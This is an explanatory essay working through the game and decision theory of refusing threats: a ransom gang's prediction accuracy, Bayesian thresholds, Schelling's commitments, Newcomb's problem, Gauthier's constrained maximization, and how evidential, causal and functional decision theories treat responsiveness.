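# How accurately must a threatener predict its target before a commitment to refuse can deter it?

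## Why does a commitment to refuse threats depend on being predicted?

A commitment to refuse threats is a policy, fixed in advance, of rejecting any demand backed by a threat of harm. A government adopts one when it announces that it will never pay ransom for hostages. The policy is meant to deter threats because people threaten in order to get something, and nobody gains by threatening a party that will give nothing. But a threatener has to choose its targets before it sees how they respond, so the policy can deter only a threatener that predicts the refusal. Real predictions contain errors, and how accurate they must be for the policy to work depends on what each side stands to gain and lose.

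A threat here means a demand backed by a harm that the threatener would rather not inflict. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defines it as an assertion that one will do, in some contingency, what one "would manifestly prefer not to do" if it arose. A homeowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, since she would want to call them anyway. If she says she will shoot, which she would rather not do, she is making a threat. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* instead classifies threats and warnings as different kinds of speech act, since a threat both binds the speaker, as a promise does, and directs the hearer, as an order does. Schelling's test of incentives is more useful for studying deterrence, because a person who gains by doing the harm will do it whether or not anyone refuses.

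The same goes for people who want the harm for its own sake. Schelling takes an example from *Measure for Measure*, where Angelo holds a prisoner whom he means to execute and has no reason to torture. When the prisoner's sister pleads for him, Angelo demands that she sleep with him and threatens to torture her brother if she refuses. Torture is now useful to Angelo, but only as a threat. If he had been certain that she would refuse, he would have had no use for it, whereas a sadist would have tortured the brother anyway.

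### The threat game

Suppose a gang can knock a company's ordering system offline for a week and demands money not to. It has a long list of companies and must choose which to threaten. (If a rival firm had hired the gang to cause the outage, no policy about paying would help.) The company first settles on a policy, becoming either a refuser, which rejects the demand, or a yielder, which pays. The gang then takes a reading, a prediction of "will refuse" or "will yield" based on whatever it can learn about the company, and decides whether to threaten it. If it does, a yielder pays and the matter ends, while a refuser does not pay and the gang attacks.

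Four quantities describe the results, all measured against an ordinary week with no threat. The units could be tens of thousands of dollars.

| What happens | Gang | Company |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, company yields | gains G = 10 | loses L = 10 |
| Threat, company refuses, gang attacks | loses C = 2 | loses D = 30 |

G and L are equal here because one side receives what the other pays. C covers hiring the attacking machines and the added risk of arrest, and D is a week of lost orders.

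*Extortion and trade negotiations* sets out when a situation like this counts as extortion. Surrender must be the threatener's best outcome and must leave the target worse off than if nothing had happened (the starting point). Carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than either backing down or never having threatened. It must also leave the target worse off than the starting point, which separates extortion from hard bargaining, where each side threatens only to walk away. The gang meets all of these conditions. Real disputes are often harder to classify because the parties disagree about the starting point. A union resisting a pay cut may take it to be existing pay, while the management takes it to be a profitable company.

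A commitment to refuse makes a difference only if D is also greater than L. Suppose a week offline cost the company 8 instead of 30. It would then refuse a demand for 10 whether or not it had promised to, and a gang that knew the figures could work this out without knowing anything about the company's character. With D at 30, a company that decides only after the threat arrives saves 20 by paying, and the gang knows this too.

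The model also assumes that the gang attacks every company that refuses. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) instead has the threatener choose whether to punish after the victim has resisted or complied. Because the threatener loses something by punishing, a threat is usually somewhat implausible from the start. The gang in the model has no such choice, perhaps because the other companies on its list are watching. This is harder for a company that refuses, because refusing would cost less than 30 on average if the gang sometimes backed down.

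### Judging the act and judging the policy

Once the gang has made its demand, paying costs 10 and refusing costs 30, so a company that judges only that choice will pay. Judging the policy of paying or refusing also means counting how often the gang threatens each kind of company. If the gang predicts perfectly, companies that pay lose 10 and companies that refuse lose nothing. If it threatens every company without predicting, those that pay still lose 10, but those that refuse lose 30. Refusing can therefore be the better policy only if the gang threatens companies that refuse less often than companies that pay.

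*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a case with the same structure. A researcher obtains the source code of a rich stock-trading program, which is enough to predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the program wires over $100 million within a day, but is very risk-averse and will release it only if confident of payment. Causal decision theory, on which an agent should choose the act with the best effects given how things stand, recommends paying once the virus is out. The researcher can foresee this and so releases the virus. Yet the same theory, applied earlier to the choice of which program to build, recommends one that refuses to pay. The paper proposes policy selection, in which an agent chooses the best rule for responding to whatever it might observe and follows that rule even after observing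 the threat.

If the program is threatened and refuses, it loses $50 million for nothing. This never happens with a perfect predictor, which would foresee the refusal and not make the threat. An imperfect predictor will sometimes make the threat anyway, and the program then takes a larger loss than if it had given in.

But prediction can matter without being perfect. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in this field, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone and leave a second box holding $1,000. Once the boxes are in place, taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone. But *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) calculates that with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, a player whose way of deciding leads to taking only the closed box expects $990,000, while one whose way of deciding leads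 to taking both expects $11,000. Philosophers still dispute which choice is rational at the moment of choosing. The gang doesn't need to settle that dispute, because it cares about what the company will do and whether it can predict that.

### Binding, and being believed

A company needs a way to make sure that it will refuse, even though paying will look better when the threat comes. For Schelling, the tactic of binding oneself depends on both making a commitment and communicating it persuasively to the other side. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, similarly says that a limit on one's own choices should be irreversible and that the opponent should be able to observe it.

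In Schelling's analysis, one binds oneself by reducing some of one's own payoffs so that the tempting option is no longer attractive. The company might sign a contract under which it forfeits 25 to a third party if it ever pays an extortionist. Paying would then cost 35 and refusing 30, so the company would refuse even when threatened. The contract works only as long as nobody can persuade the third party to waive the money. Reputation can also bind a target. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a potential target that publicly announces it will never give in would lose credibility by giving in, which makes its refusal more believable.

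Schelling's everyday examples include the time lock on a bank vault, the rule at many universities that stops instructors from changing a grade once they have recorded it, and the sign on some trucks saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks. The truck meets both conditions, because the driver cannot open the locks and a robber can learn this from the sign.

Without the sign, the lock protects the cargo but may get the driver hurt. Similarly, if the company keeps its contract secret, the gang expects it to yield and threatens it, the company refuses, and the attack goes ahead. The company loses 30 where an ordinary yielder would have lost 10, so the unseen commitment leaves it 20 worse off. The gang loses 2, and would have stayed away had it known. Schelling gives a similar example of soldiers policing a riot who cannot take in the mob's threats. If the mob believes that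 they can, it may make a threat, fail, and have to carry it out, which hurts both sides. Obstinacy therefore helps the target only if the threatener sees it before committing itself.

An announcement alone rarely shows that a company will refuse to pay, because a company that would pay can publish the same one. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence*, observes that when the United States promises to defend its allies, saying it will fight does not make it true, and others do not always believe it even when it is true. The gang therefore has to estimate what the company would do from evidence such as contracts, past conduct or the board's temperament. Until a threat arrives, a company that would refuse may behave exactly like one that would pay, so the difference between them can influence the gang only through this estimate.

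Much of the writing on deterrence, that chapter included, is about threatening to retaliate. The company could do this by pledging a large bounty for the capture of anyone who attacks or threatens it. If the bounty imposed an expected loss of 12 on the gang, threatening would not pay even against a company certain to hand over the 10. Refusal, the kind of deterrence considered here, takes away the prize without adding to the gang's losses. Schelling wrote that protection against extortion depends on "refusal, unavailability, or inability, to negotiate". The weakness of relying on refusal alone is that the gang loses only 2 when it threatens a refuser but gains 10 when it threatens a yielder, so one payment covers five failed threats.

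### Equilibrium

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a strategy as a program that specifies what a player will do at every point where it might have to choose. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. If we set the reading aside, the threat game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In the first, the gang threatens and the company yields, because the company would lose 20 more by refusing and the gang would give up 10 by holding back. In the second, the company's policy is to refuse and the gang leaves it alone. The company would prefer the second, since it loses nothing by a policy that is never tested. But if the company can still choose after the threat, reasoning backwards from the last move leads to the first equilibrium, because the company will pay and so the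 gang will threaten. Commitment matters because it removes the company's choice after the threat.

Players may also randomise, and an equilibrium in which at least one does is called mixed. If the company refuses with probability 5/6, the gang's average gain from a threat is 1/6 × 10 − 5/6 × 2 = 0. Any refusal probability of at least 5/6 therefore supports an equilibrium without threats.

In a small example from Slantchev, a commitment helps a country only if the other side knows about it. Two countries in a crisis each decide whether to escalate. If both do, each loses 5; if only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1; if neither does, nothing changes. In the mixed equilibrium, each escalates with probability 1/5 and expects −0.2. If one country first makes it visibly impossible for itself to back down, the other gives way and the committed country gets 1. If it makes the same commitment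 unseen, the other country still escalates with probability 1/5, and the committed country expects 4/5 × 1 − 1/5 × 5 = −0.2, the same as without the commitment.

### What a reading does to the gang's beliefs

The gang usually has some evidence about whether the company will refuse, but that evidence is sometimes wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The gang starts with the odds, before any reading, that the company is a refuser. If the reading is "will refuse", the gang multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that reading is for a refuser than for a yielder. The product is the odds after the reading.

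Suppose that one company in five on the gang's list is a refuser, and that the reading is right for 80% of refusers and 80% of yielders. The proportion of refusers is the refuser share, written ρ, and here it gives starting odds of 1 to 4 that a company is a refuser. "Will refuse" comes up for 80% of refusers and 20% of yielders, a likelihood ratio of 4, so the odds after that reading are 4 to 4, or even. Of 100 companies, for example, 20 are refusers and 80 are yielders, and "will refuse" comes up for 16 of each.

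So if the gang's reading is "will refuse", and its readings are right four times in five, it should still put the chance that the company will refuse at only 1/2. A threat then earns 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 2 = 4 on average, so the gang threatens the company anyway. If the company is a refuser, it loses 30.

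## How accurate must the prediction be?

A commitment to refuse leaves the company better off only if two conditions hold. First, the gang must lose money, on average, by threatening companies it predicts will refuse. Second, it must mistake refusers for yielders rarely enough that refusers lose less than yielders do. Each condition sets a minimum accuracy. If one in five companies on the gang's list is a refuser, predicting correctly four times in five is not accurate enough to meet the first condition.

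### The gang's threshold

Let p be the probability, once the gang has its reading, that the company will refuse. A threat then earns the gang (1 − p)G − pC on average. Assuming that the gang holds back when it would only break even, it makes no threat if

pC ≥ (1 − p)G.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)C gives

p/(1 − p) ≥ G/C.

The left side is the odds of refusal. With G = 10 and C = 2, the right side is 5, so the gang holds back only if the company is at least five times as likely to refuse as to pay. The equivalent minimum probability of refusal is called the cut-off share, and it equals G/(G + C), or five sixths in this example.

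A reading of "will refuse" multiplies the starting odds, ρ/(1 − ρ), by the likelihood ratio, which is q/(1 − q) if the reading is right with the same probability q for refusers and yielders. The gang therefore holds back after reading "will refuse" if

ρ/(1 − ρ) × q/(1 − q) ≥ G/C,

and solving for q gives

q ≥ G(1 − ρ) / (G(1 − ρ) + Cρ).

When one company in five is a refuser, the odds of refusal start at 1 to 4 and have to reach 5 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least 20. That requires an accuracy of at least 20/21, or 95.2%. Of 100 companies, the threatener would then predict "will refuse" for about 19 of the 20 refusers and 4 of the 80 yielders. The requirement is this strict because yielders far outnumber refusers, so even a small error rate puts many yielders in the group predicted to refuse.

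### The company's threshold

Now suppose that the gang does act on its readings, threatening the companies it reads as yielders and leaving the others alone. It threatens a refuser only by mistake, with probability 1 − q, and the refuser then loses D. It threatens a yielder whenever it reads the yielder correctly, with probability q, and the yielder loses L. Refusing is at least as good as yielding if

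(1 − q)D ≤ qL,

which rearranges to

q ≥ D/(D + L).

With D = 30 and L = 10, the threshold is 75% accuracy, where refusers and yielders both lose 7.5 on average. At 90% accuracy, a refuser loses 3 on average and a yielder loses 9. At 60%, a refuser loses 12 and a yielder loses 6.

This condition doesn't depend on the gang's payoffs or the share of refusers. A company can calculate its own threshold from its own losses, but to calculate the gang's threshold it also needs to know the gang's gains and costs and what the other companies on the list are like.

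### Which threshold decides the matter

Accuracy has to reach the higher of the two thresholds. Which one is higher depends on how many companies on the list are refusers.

| Share of refusers | Likelihood ratio the gang needs | Gang's threshold | Company's threshold | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 97.8% | 75% | 97.8% |
| 20% | 20 | 95.2% | 75% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 5 | 83.3% | 75% | 83.3% |
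| 62.5% | 3 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 55.6% | 75% | 75% |

When fewer than 62.5% of companies refuse, the gang's threshold is the higher one, and companies' average losses drop suddenly once accuracy crosses it. Suppose half of them refuse. At 80% accuracy, the odds that a company predicted to refuse will do so are only 4 to 1, so the gang threatens every company and a refuser loses 30. At 85%, the odds exceed 5 to 1 and the gang stops threatening companies it predicts will refuse. A refuser's average loss falls to 4.5, and a yielder's falls from 10 to 8.5.

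When four fifths of companies refuse, the gang will act even on quite inaccurate predictions, but a company may still do better to yield. At 60% accuracy, the gang leaves alone any company it predicts will refuse, but it also wrongly predicts that two in five refusers will yield. That error rate is high enough to make refusing cost twice as much as yielding.

If more than five sixths of companies refuse, the cut-off share, a gang with no reading makes no threats, because threatening a company picked at random loses money on average. A reading can bring threats back. If nine tenths of companies refuse, the odds that a company will refuse start at 9 to 1, and a reading of "will yield" brings them below the break-even odds of 5 to 1 once accuracy exceeds 9/14, or 64.3%. At 70% accuracy the gang threatens the companies that look like yielders, and refusers lose 9 on average and yielders 7, whereas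 neither would lose anything if the gang had no reading.

When refusers are so common that the gang threatens nobody, yielders are safe too. If maintaining a commitment costs money, such as legal fees for a penalty contract, each company would save by dropping its own and relying on everyone else's. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, discusses similar free-riding among people who choose which bargains to accept. Those who accept only fair terms discourage others from demanding unfair ones, which also benefits people who will accept any terms that leave them some gain. In one of Koons's examples, two people get 2 each if both insist on fair terms and 1 each if both accept any gain, yet each does better by accepting any gain, whatever the other does. Koons's remedy is for those who insist on fair terms to refuse to deal with those who don't. To apply it, companies would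 have to shun any firm willing to pay extortionists.

### Higher stakes and cheaper threats

The company's threshold can also be written as q/(1 − q) ≥ D/L, so the gang must make at least D/L correct readings for each mistake, or three in the standing example. If a week offline cost the company 90 instead of 30, the required ratio would be nine to one, or 90% accuracy. If it cost 990, the threshold would be 99%. A target with a lot to lose therefore needs a threatener that reads it very accurately.

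A lower C raises the gang's threshold in the same way. Suppose hiring the attacking machines becomes so cheap, and arrest so unlikely, that C falls from 2 to 0.2. One payment then covers the losses from fifty failed threats. If half the companies refuse, the gang now needs 98.0% accuracy, up from 83.3%, before it will spare a company it predicts will refuse. The cut-off share also rises to 98.0%, so other refusers protect a company much less.

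A smaller demand lowers the gang's threshold but raises the company's. If the gang demands 1 instead of 10, G and L both fall to 1. A failed threat then costs the gang twice what a successful one earns, and with one refuser in five, its threshold drops from 95.2% to 66.7%. But a company that refuses then risks 30 to save 1, so its threshold rises from 75% to 96.8%. With either demand, the accuracy required is above 95%.

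### When the two kinds of error differ

A gang may be better at recognising one kind of company than the other. Let m be the chance that it misreads a refuser as a yielder, and f the chance that it misreads a yielder as a refuser. "Will refuse" then comes up for a share 1 − m of refusers and a share f of yielders, and the likelihood ratio is (1 − m)/f. The gang acts on that reading if

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 − m)/f ≥ G/C,

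and if it does, refusing is at least as good as yielding when

mD ≤ (1 − f)L.

Both conditions reduce to the earlier ones when m and f both equal 1 − q.

Once the gang acts on its readings, mistaking refusers for yielders weakens the case for refusing more than mistaking yielders for refusers does. The advantage of refusing over yielding is (1 − f)L − mD, where m is the share of refusers misread, f is the share of yielders misread, L is the loss from meeting the demand, and D is the damage from an attack. Each percentage point added to m reduces the advantage by 0.3, because more refusers are attacked. Each point added to f reduces it by 0.1, because more yielders escape a demand they would have met.

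Misread yielders affect whether the gang acts on its readings more than misread refusers do. When one company in five refuses, the gang needs a likelihood ratio of 20, so the share of yielders it misreads as refusers (f) cannot exceed 5%, even if it never misreads a refuser. Three gangs can therefore treat a refuser very differently even if each is right 90% of the time, averaged equally over refusers and yielders.

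| Refusers misread (m) | Yielders misread (f) | Likelihood ratio | Refuser's loss if 20% refuse | Refuser's loss if 50% refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5.4 | 30 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| 18% | 2% | 41 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The gang in the last row needs strong evidence before it classifies a company as a refuser, so it is the only one of the three that a commitment can deter when refusers are scarce. When half the companies refuse, all three gangs act on their predictions, and the gang in the last row harms refusers the most.

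Average accuracy can therefore mislead a company that is choosing its policy. If a gang never misreads a yielder but misreads 35% of refusers, its accuracy averaged over the two types is 82.5%, and a refuser loses 10.5 while a yielder loses 10. If it misread half the yielders and only 10% of refusers, its average accuracy would be 70%. But where four fifths of companies refuse, the gang would still act on its readings, and a refuser would lose 3 while a yielder would lose 5.

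### Break-even accuracy in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, only the average of the predictor's accuracy on the two choices matters. Suppose the predictor is right with probability a about players who take only the closed box, and with probability b about players who take both boxes. Taking only the closed box has an expected value of a × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of (1 − b) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking only the closed box therefore has the higher expected value when a + b > 1.001, which means an average accuracy above 0.5005.

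Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, states this condition in terms of the average of the two accuracies, which must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 50.05%. It would be somewhat higher if each extra dollar were worth less to the player as the total grew. Lewis says that even a poor simulation of the player could meet this standard.

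Lewis would still take the thousand however reliable the predictor was. Two theories of rational choice lead to different choices once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. That dispute matters less to a company adopting a policy, because the company commits before the gang assesses it and the commitment can affect what the gang sees.

To see why the company needs 75% and Newcomb's player barely more than half, it helps to rewrite the company's condition as

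(2q − 1)L ≥ (1 − q)(D − L).

With equal errors, the condition in Newcomb's problem is (2q − 1) × $1,000,000 > $1,000. The left side of each condition is the policy's benefit, which is how much it changes the other side's behaviour multiplied by what that change is worth. The right side is the policy's cost. Newcomb's player always gives up the $1,000, but that is only a thousandth of the prize. A refuser pays extra only when the gang misreads it, but then the extra is 20, twice the payment it was trying to avoid. If a week offline cost 10.01 instead of 30, the company's threshold would also be just over 50%.

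The predictor in Newcomb's problem has no equivalent of the gang's threshold, because it fills the box by a fixed rule and has no profit to protect. The gang does have a profit to protect, and if only a tenth of companies refuse, it will ignore a reading that is right 97% of the time. The break-even accuracy in Newcomb's problem can therefore be far lower than the accuracy that deterrence needs.

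### From cooperation to threats

The philosopher David Gauthier worked out a similar threshold for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Gauthier compares "straightforward maximizers", who always defect, with "constrained maximizers", who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return. As Koons explains the argument, someone who really is a constrained maximizer is more likely to look like one, and so gets more chances to cooperate.

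Gauthier calls people translucent because others can read their dispositions, but only imperfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public before acting. An example would be a company whose board debates its ransom policy in front of shareholders.

*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) sets out the calculation. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation u″, mutual defection u′ and being exploited 0. Let w be the share of constrained maximizers in the population and s the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let e be the chance that a constrained maximizer fails to recognise a straightforward one and suffers exploitation. (Gauthier's own letters for s, e and w are p, q and r.) The expected payoffs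 are

constrained: u′ + ws(u″ − u′) − (1 − w)eu′

straightforward: u′ + we(1 − u′).

Constrained maximizers do better if

s/e > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − w)u′ / (w(u″ − u′)).

If mutual cooperation is worth 2/3 and mutual defection 1/3, the right side is (1 + w)/w, which is 3 when half the population are constrained maximizers and 11 when a tenth are. To convert this into an accuracy, suppose that everyone reads everyone else correctly with the same probability q, independently. Mutual recognition then has probability q², and exploitation, which requires one right reading and one wrong one, has probability q(1 − q). Their ratio is q/(1 − q), the same likelihood ratio as in the threat game. The accuracy thresholds are therefore 75% and 91.7%, compared with 83.3% and 97.8% for a gang facing the same shares of refusers.

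In both settings, prediction must be more accurate when fewer people are committed, but for different reasons. Rare constrained maximizers have few partners to gain from and many exploiters to avoid. Rare refusers suffer because the gang knows they are rare and therefore doubts any prediction that a target will refuse.

*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) argues that constrained maximizers do better than straightforward maximizers only if their chance of cooperating is large enough to make up for being exploited from time to time. This corrects an earlier essay in which Gauthier had argued that having some chance was enough, because straightforward maximizers have none. If being exploited is worth 0, the chance of detecting a straightforward maximizer, multiplied by the payoff from cooperation, must exceed the payoff from mutual defection. With the payoffs above, that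 means detecting more than half of them. Likewise, the company gains from its commitment only if the threats it avoids outweigh the attacks it suffers. The paper adds that everyone must know how good everyone else is at reading dispositions. A company that doesn't know the gang's accuracy can't tell whether it is above 75%.

Gauthier's comparison also takes other people's dispositions as given. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what happens if an agent's choice of disposition affects the choices of others, and disputes Gauthier's argument even for fully transparent agents. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, but argues that it may apply only to one person joining a population of simple rule-followers. The company's threshold likewise holds only for one company on a long list,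 facing a gang whose rule is already settled. If the company were so prominent that others copied its policy, its commitment would change the share of refusers and therefore the gang's threshold.

Capraro and Halpern's *Translucent Players* (2016) gives a simpler condition. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. A player who intends to cooperate believes that the other will cooperate with probability β. The player also believes that, if they switch to defection, the other will notice with probability α and defect in response. Cooperating is worth βb − c and switching is worth (1 − α)βb, so, ignoring ties, cooperation is rational if and only if αβb > c. For example, if c = 1, b = 3 and β = 2/3, α must exceed 1/2.

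This condition, as in the company's case, depends on how much the other side's behaviour changes when one's own policy does. But α is only the player's belief, and it may be too high. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments by Gilovich and colleagues in which people overestimated how well others could read their inner states, and liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. If a company's directors make the same mistake, they will expect the gang to see their resolve more clearly than it does, and may commit to refusing when yielding would cost less.

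According to MacIntosh (2013), Gauthier held in 1984 that it was rational both to keep an assurance of cooperation and to carry out a retaliatory threat that had failed to deter, but by 1994 he held this only of assurances. Gauthier acknowledges in the later paper, *Assure and Threaten*, that its argument sometimes departs significantly from his earlier work. A company that the gang has misread is in a similar position to someone whose deterrent threat has failed, although refusing a demand is not retaliation. A cooperator who keeps an assurance has usually gained from the other person's trust, whereas the company has gained nothing from this gang and will lose 20 more by refusing than by paying.

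The economist Robert Frank suggested that emotions can make commitments visible. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) models how people might come to have tastes that bind them to actions they will later find unattractive. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people who are known to blush have a great advantage when others decide whom to trust. A founder who is visibly too proud ever to pay an extortionist would have a similar advantage.

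Bayes' rule gives the accuracy that such a signal needs. Suppose that a partner gains g by trusting an honest person and loses l by trusting a cheat, and that a share h of people are honest. The partner should trust someone who seems honest if

h/(1 − h) × likelihood ratio ≥ l/g.

This condition has the same form as the gang's, with l/g in place of G/C. If half of people are honest and misplaced trust loses twice what well-placed trust gains, the likelihood ratio must be at least 2, so predictions must be at least 66.7% accurate. The gang needs 83.3% accuracy when half the companies refuse, because a successful threat earns five times what a failed one costs.

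A signal below the threshold also does more harm in the threat game than in the game where people seek deals. An honest person whose honesty nobody can detect misses a deal but is no worse off than before. If the gang cannot tell refusers from yielders, and fewer than five sixths of companies refuse, it threatens every company, and each refuser loses 30.

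## Can a threatener predict well and still not be deterred?

A gang can predict most companies correctly even if their decisions don't affect its predictions. Suppose nine in ten companies on its list would pay, and the gang predicts that all of them will. It is right 90% of the time, but a company that switches from paying to refusing still gets the same prediction and therefore the same threat, and loses 30 instead of 10. The gang also has little reason to improve its method. Threatening everyone earns it 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8 per company, and perfect predictions would raise that only to 9.

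For refusal to pay, the reading has to change when the company's policy does. Responsiveness, written R, is the increase in the chance of a "will refuse" reading when a company changes its policy from yielding to refusing. Let m again be the chance that the gang misreads the company as a yielder when its policy is to refuse. If its policy is to yield, the chance of a "will yield" reading is m + R. When the gang threatens exactly those companies it reads as yielders, refusing is at least as good as yielding if

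mD ≤ (m + R)L,

which rearranges to

R ≥ m(D − L)/L.

With D = 30 and L = 10, R must be at least 2m, so refusing has to remove at least twice as much risk of a threat as it leaves. If R is zero, the condition holds only when m is also zero, meaning the gang would have left the company alone whatever its policy. If R is zero and m is not, refusing prevents no threats and costs the company 20 more than giving in each time one arrives.

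If the reading is right with the same probability q under either policy, R equals 2q − 1, so responsiveness rises with accuracy. The 75% threshold relies on this relationship, with q as the accuracy a single company would face whichever policy it chose. Statistics about different companies may not measure that accuracy.

### When refusers do better but refusing doesn't help

Suppose the gang's list has 100 companies from a northern country, of which 90 refuse, and 100 from a southern country, of which 10 refuse. The gang looks only at the country and predicts that northern companies will refuse and southern ones will yield, so it is right about 90% of refusers and 90% of yielders. Half the companies on the list refuse, so this accuracy is above both the gang's threshold of 83.3% and the company's threshold of 75%. The gang threatens every southern company and no northern ones.

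Ten of the 100 refusers are southern and lose 30 each, so refusers lose 3 on average. Ninety of the 100 yielders are southern and lose 10 each, so yielders lose 9 on average. Yet no yielder would gain by becoming a refuser, because a southern yielder would lose 30 instead of 10 and a northern one loses nothing under either policy.

An experiment that assigned the two policies to companies at random would reveal the problem. The gang would predict refusal for about half of each group, so the measured responsiveness would be zero. Comparing companies that already refuse with companies that already yield gives a difference of 80 percentage points, all of it due to where they are based.

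The gang's threshold and the company's threshold therefore depend on different facts. The gang only needs a clue that correlates with refusal, such as the company's country, but the company needs a change in its own policy to change the gang's prediction.

### Which readings change with the policy?

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) points out that someone can predict a choice in Newcomb's problem without modelling how the player reasons. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English to take both. The predictor might also know how the player has acted before, or have painted the $1,000 box in the player's favourite colour to make it hard to resist. A gang could use similar methods to predict its target, and a new policy of refusing would affect some of those predictions more than others.

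Nationality gives almost no responsiveness, if any. Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, describes a possible weak link. If a tenth of Scots read the same fairy tale as children, and it helps explain their choice, supposing that one of them chooses differently may mean supposing that the others do too. But even if a tenth of southern companies changed policy together, the share of southern refusers would only rise from 10% to 20%, and the gang would keep threatening the south until that share reached five sixths.

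A founder's commitment to refuse can't deter a gang that predicts only from the founder's genes. If the gang had the founder's DNA and knew of a variant common among stubborn people, its predictions might be excellent, but resolving never to pay would leave the DNA, and therefore the prediction, unchanged.

If the gang predicts from the company's past conduct, a policy of refusal adopted this morning won't change today's prediction, because the company's record is still the same. The prediction may change later if the company refuses a demand and the gang hears of it.

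A gang can also predict payment because it knows how to cause it, as with the painted box. For example, it might send its demands late on Friday, when the junior manager on duty usually pays. A company that doesn't let junior managers decide will prove the prediction wrong, but only after the gang has made the threat.

A shrewd observer's impression may be partly responsive to a commitment. Suppose a gang member phones the directors, posing as a journalist, and listens to how they talk. If she picks up only their general temperament, a mild-mannered board will still sound to her like one that pays, even if it has signed an unbreakable penalty contract. But if adopting the policy has changed how the directors talk about ransom, she may notice.

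Running the target's decision procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsiveness. If the company uses software to decide how to answer demands, and the gang runs an exact, current copy, the simulation is fully responsive because any change of policy will show up in the copy. But if the gang stole its copy before the company changed the policy, responsiveness is zero. A lawyer who finds the company's penalty contract in a public register gives the gang a highly responsive reading without modelling anyone's reasoning.

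The stolen copy is an extreme case of a common problem: threateners may work from old information. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) recommends committing now to whatever actions one would have wanted to commit to earlier. It argues in a footnote that predictions made before this commitment hardly matter, because nobody has been modelling people in enough detail. That may be true of the idealised predictors in the post, but a gang can do harm without a detailed model. If it relies on last year's file, it will threaten a company that became a refuser this year.

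### Three theories of choice

Suppose a founder chooses a policy after the gang has taken its reading, but before learning whether the gang will make a demand. Three decision theories treat the link between the founder's choice and the reading differently.

Evidential decision theory recommends the option with the best expected outcome given that one chooses it, so every correlation between the choice and the outcome counts. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, and the choice can't change a reading the gang has already taken. Functional decision theory treats the choice as the output of a decision procedure and recommends the output that would have the best results, given everything that depends on it.

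*Functional Decision Theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls this relation subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because both compute the same sum. A predictor's accurate model of the founder is related to the founder in the same way. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a correlation, because choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Ordinary cause and effect counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

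In the threat game, each theory multiplies the probability of a threat by the loss that would follow, but they use different probabilities:

evidential: P(threat | policy)

causal: P(threat | do(policy))

functional: P(threat | do(the decision procedure outputs policy)).

Here "do" means changing one thing, along with whatever depends on it, and holding everything else fixed.

Suppose two gangs each predict whether a founder will refuse a threat. The first gang tests founders for a gene that half of them carry. Carriers refuse 90% of the time and non-carriers 10% of the time, and the founder doesn't know whether she is a carrier. The second gang uses a model of the founder's reasoning that is right 90% of the time, whichever policy she chooses. Half of all founders refuse, and before deciding, this founder thinks there is a 50% chance of a threat. Her expected losses are then as follows.

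| Theory | Gene: refuse | Gene: yield | Model: refuse | Model: yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Causal | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Functional | 15 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Evidential decision theory recommends refusing both gangs, causal decision theory recommends yielding to both, and functional decision theory recommends refusing only the gang with the model. Functional decision theory's advice matches the responsiveness of the readings, which is zero for the gene and 0.8 for the model. If the founder took a genetic test, evidential decision theory would recommend yielding to the gene-reading gang as well, because her choice would no longer be evidence about her genes. The same is true of nationality, since a southern founder already knows her company is southern.

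*Functional Decision Theory* separates the two kinds of case with a thought experiment in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A follower of causal decision theory would gladly bind herself to take one box before Newcomb's predictor makes its prediction, because that would change the prediction. She would turn down an offer to bind herself not to smoke, because that would not affect whether she has the lesion. Likewise, a founder would want to bind herself before a gang predicts her behavior if it does so by modeling her, but not if it does so by reading her genes.

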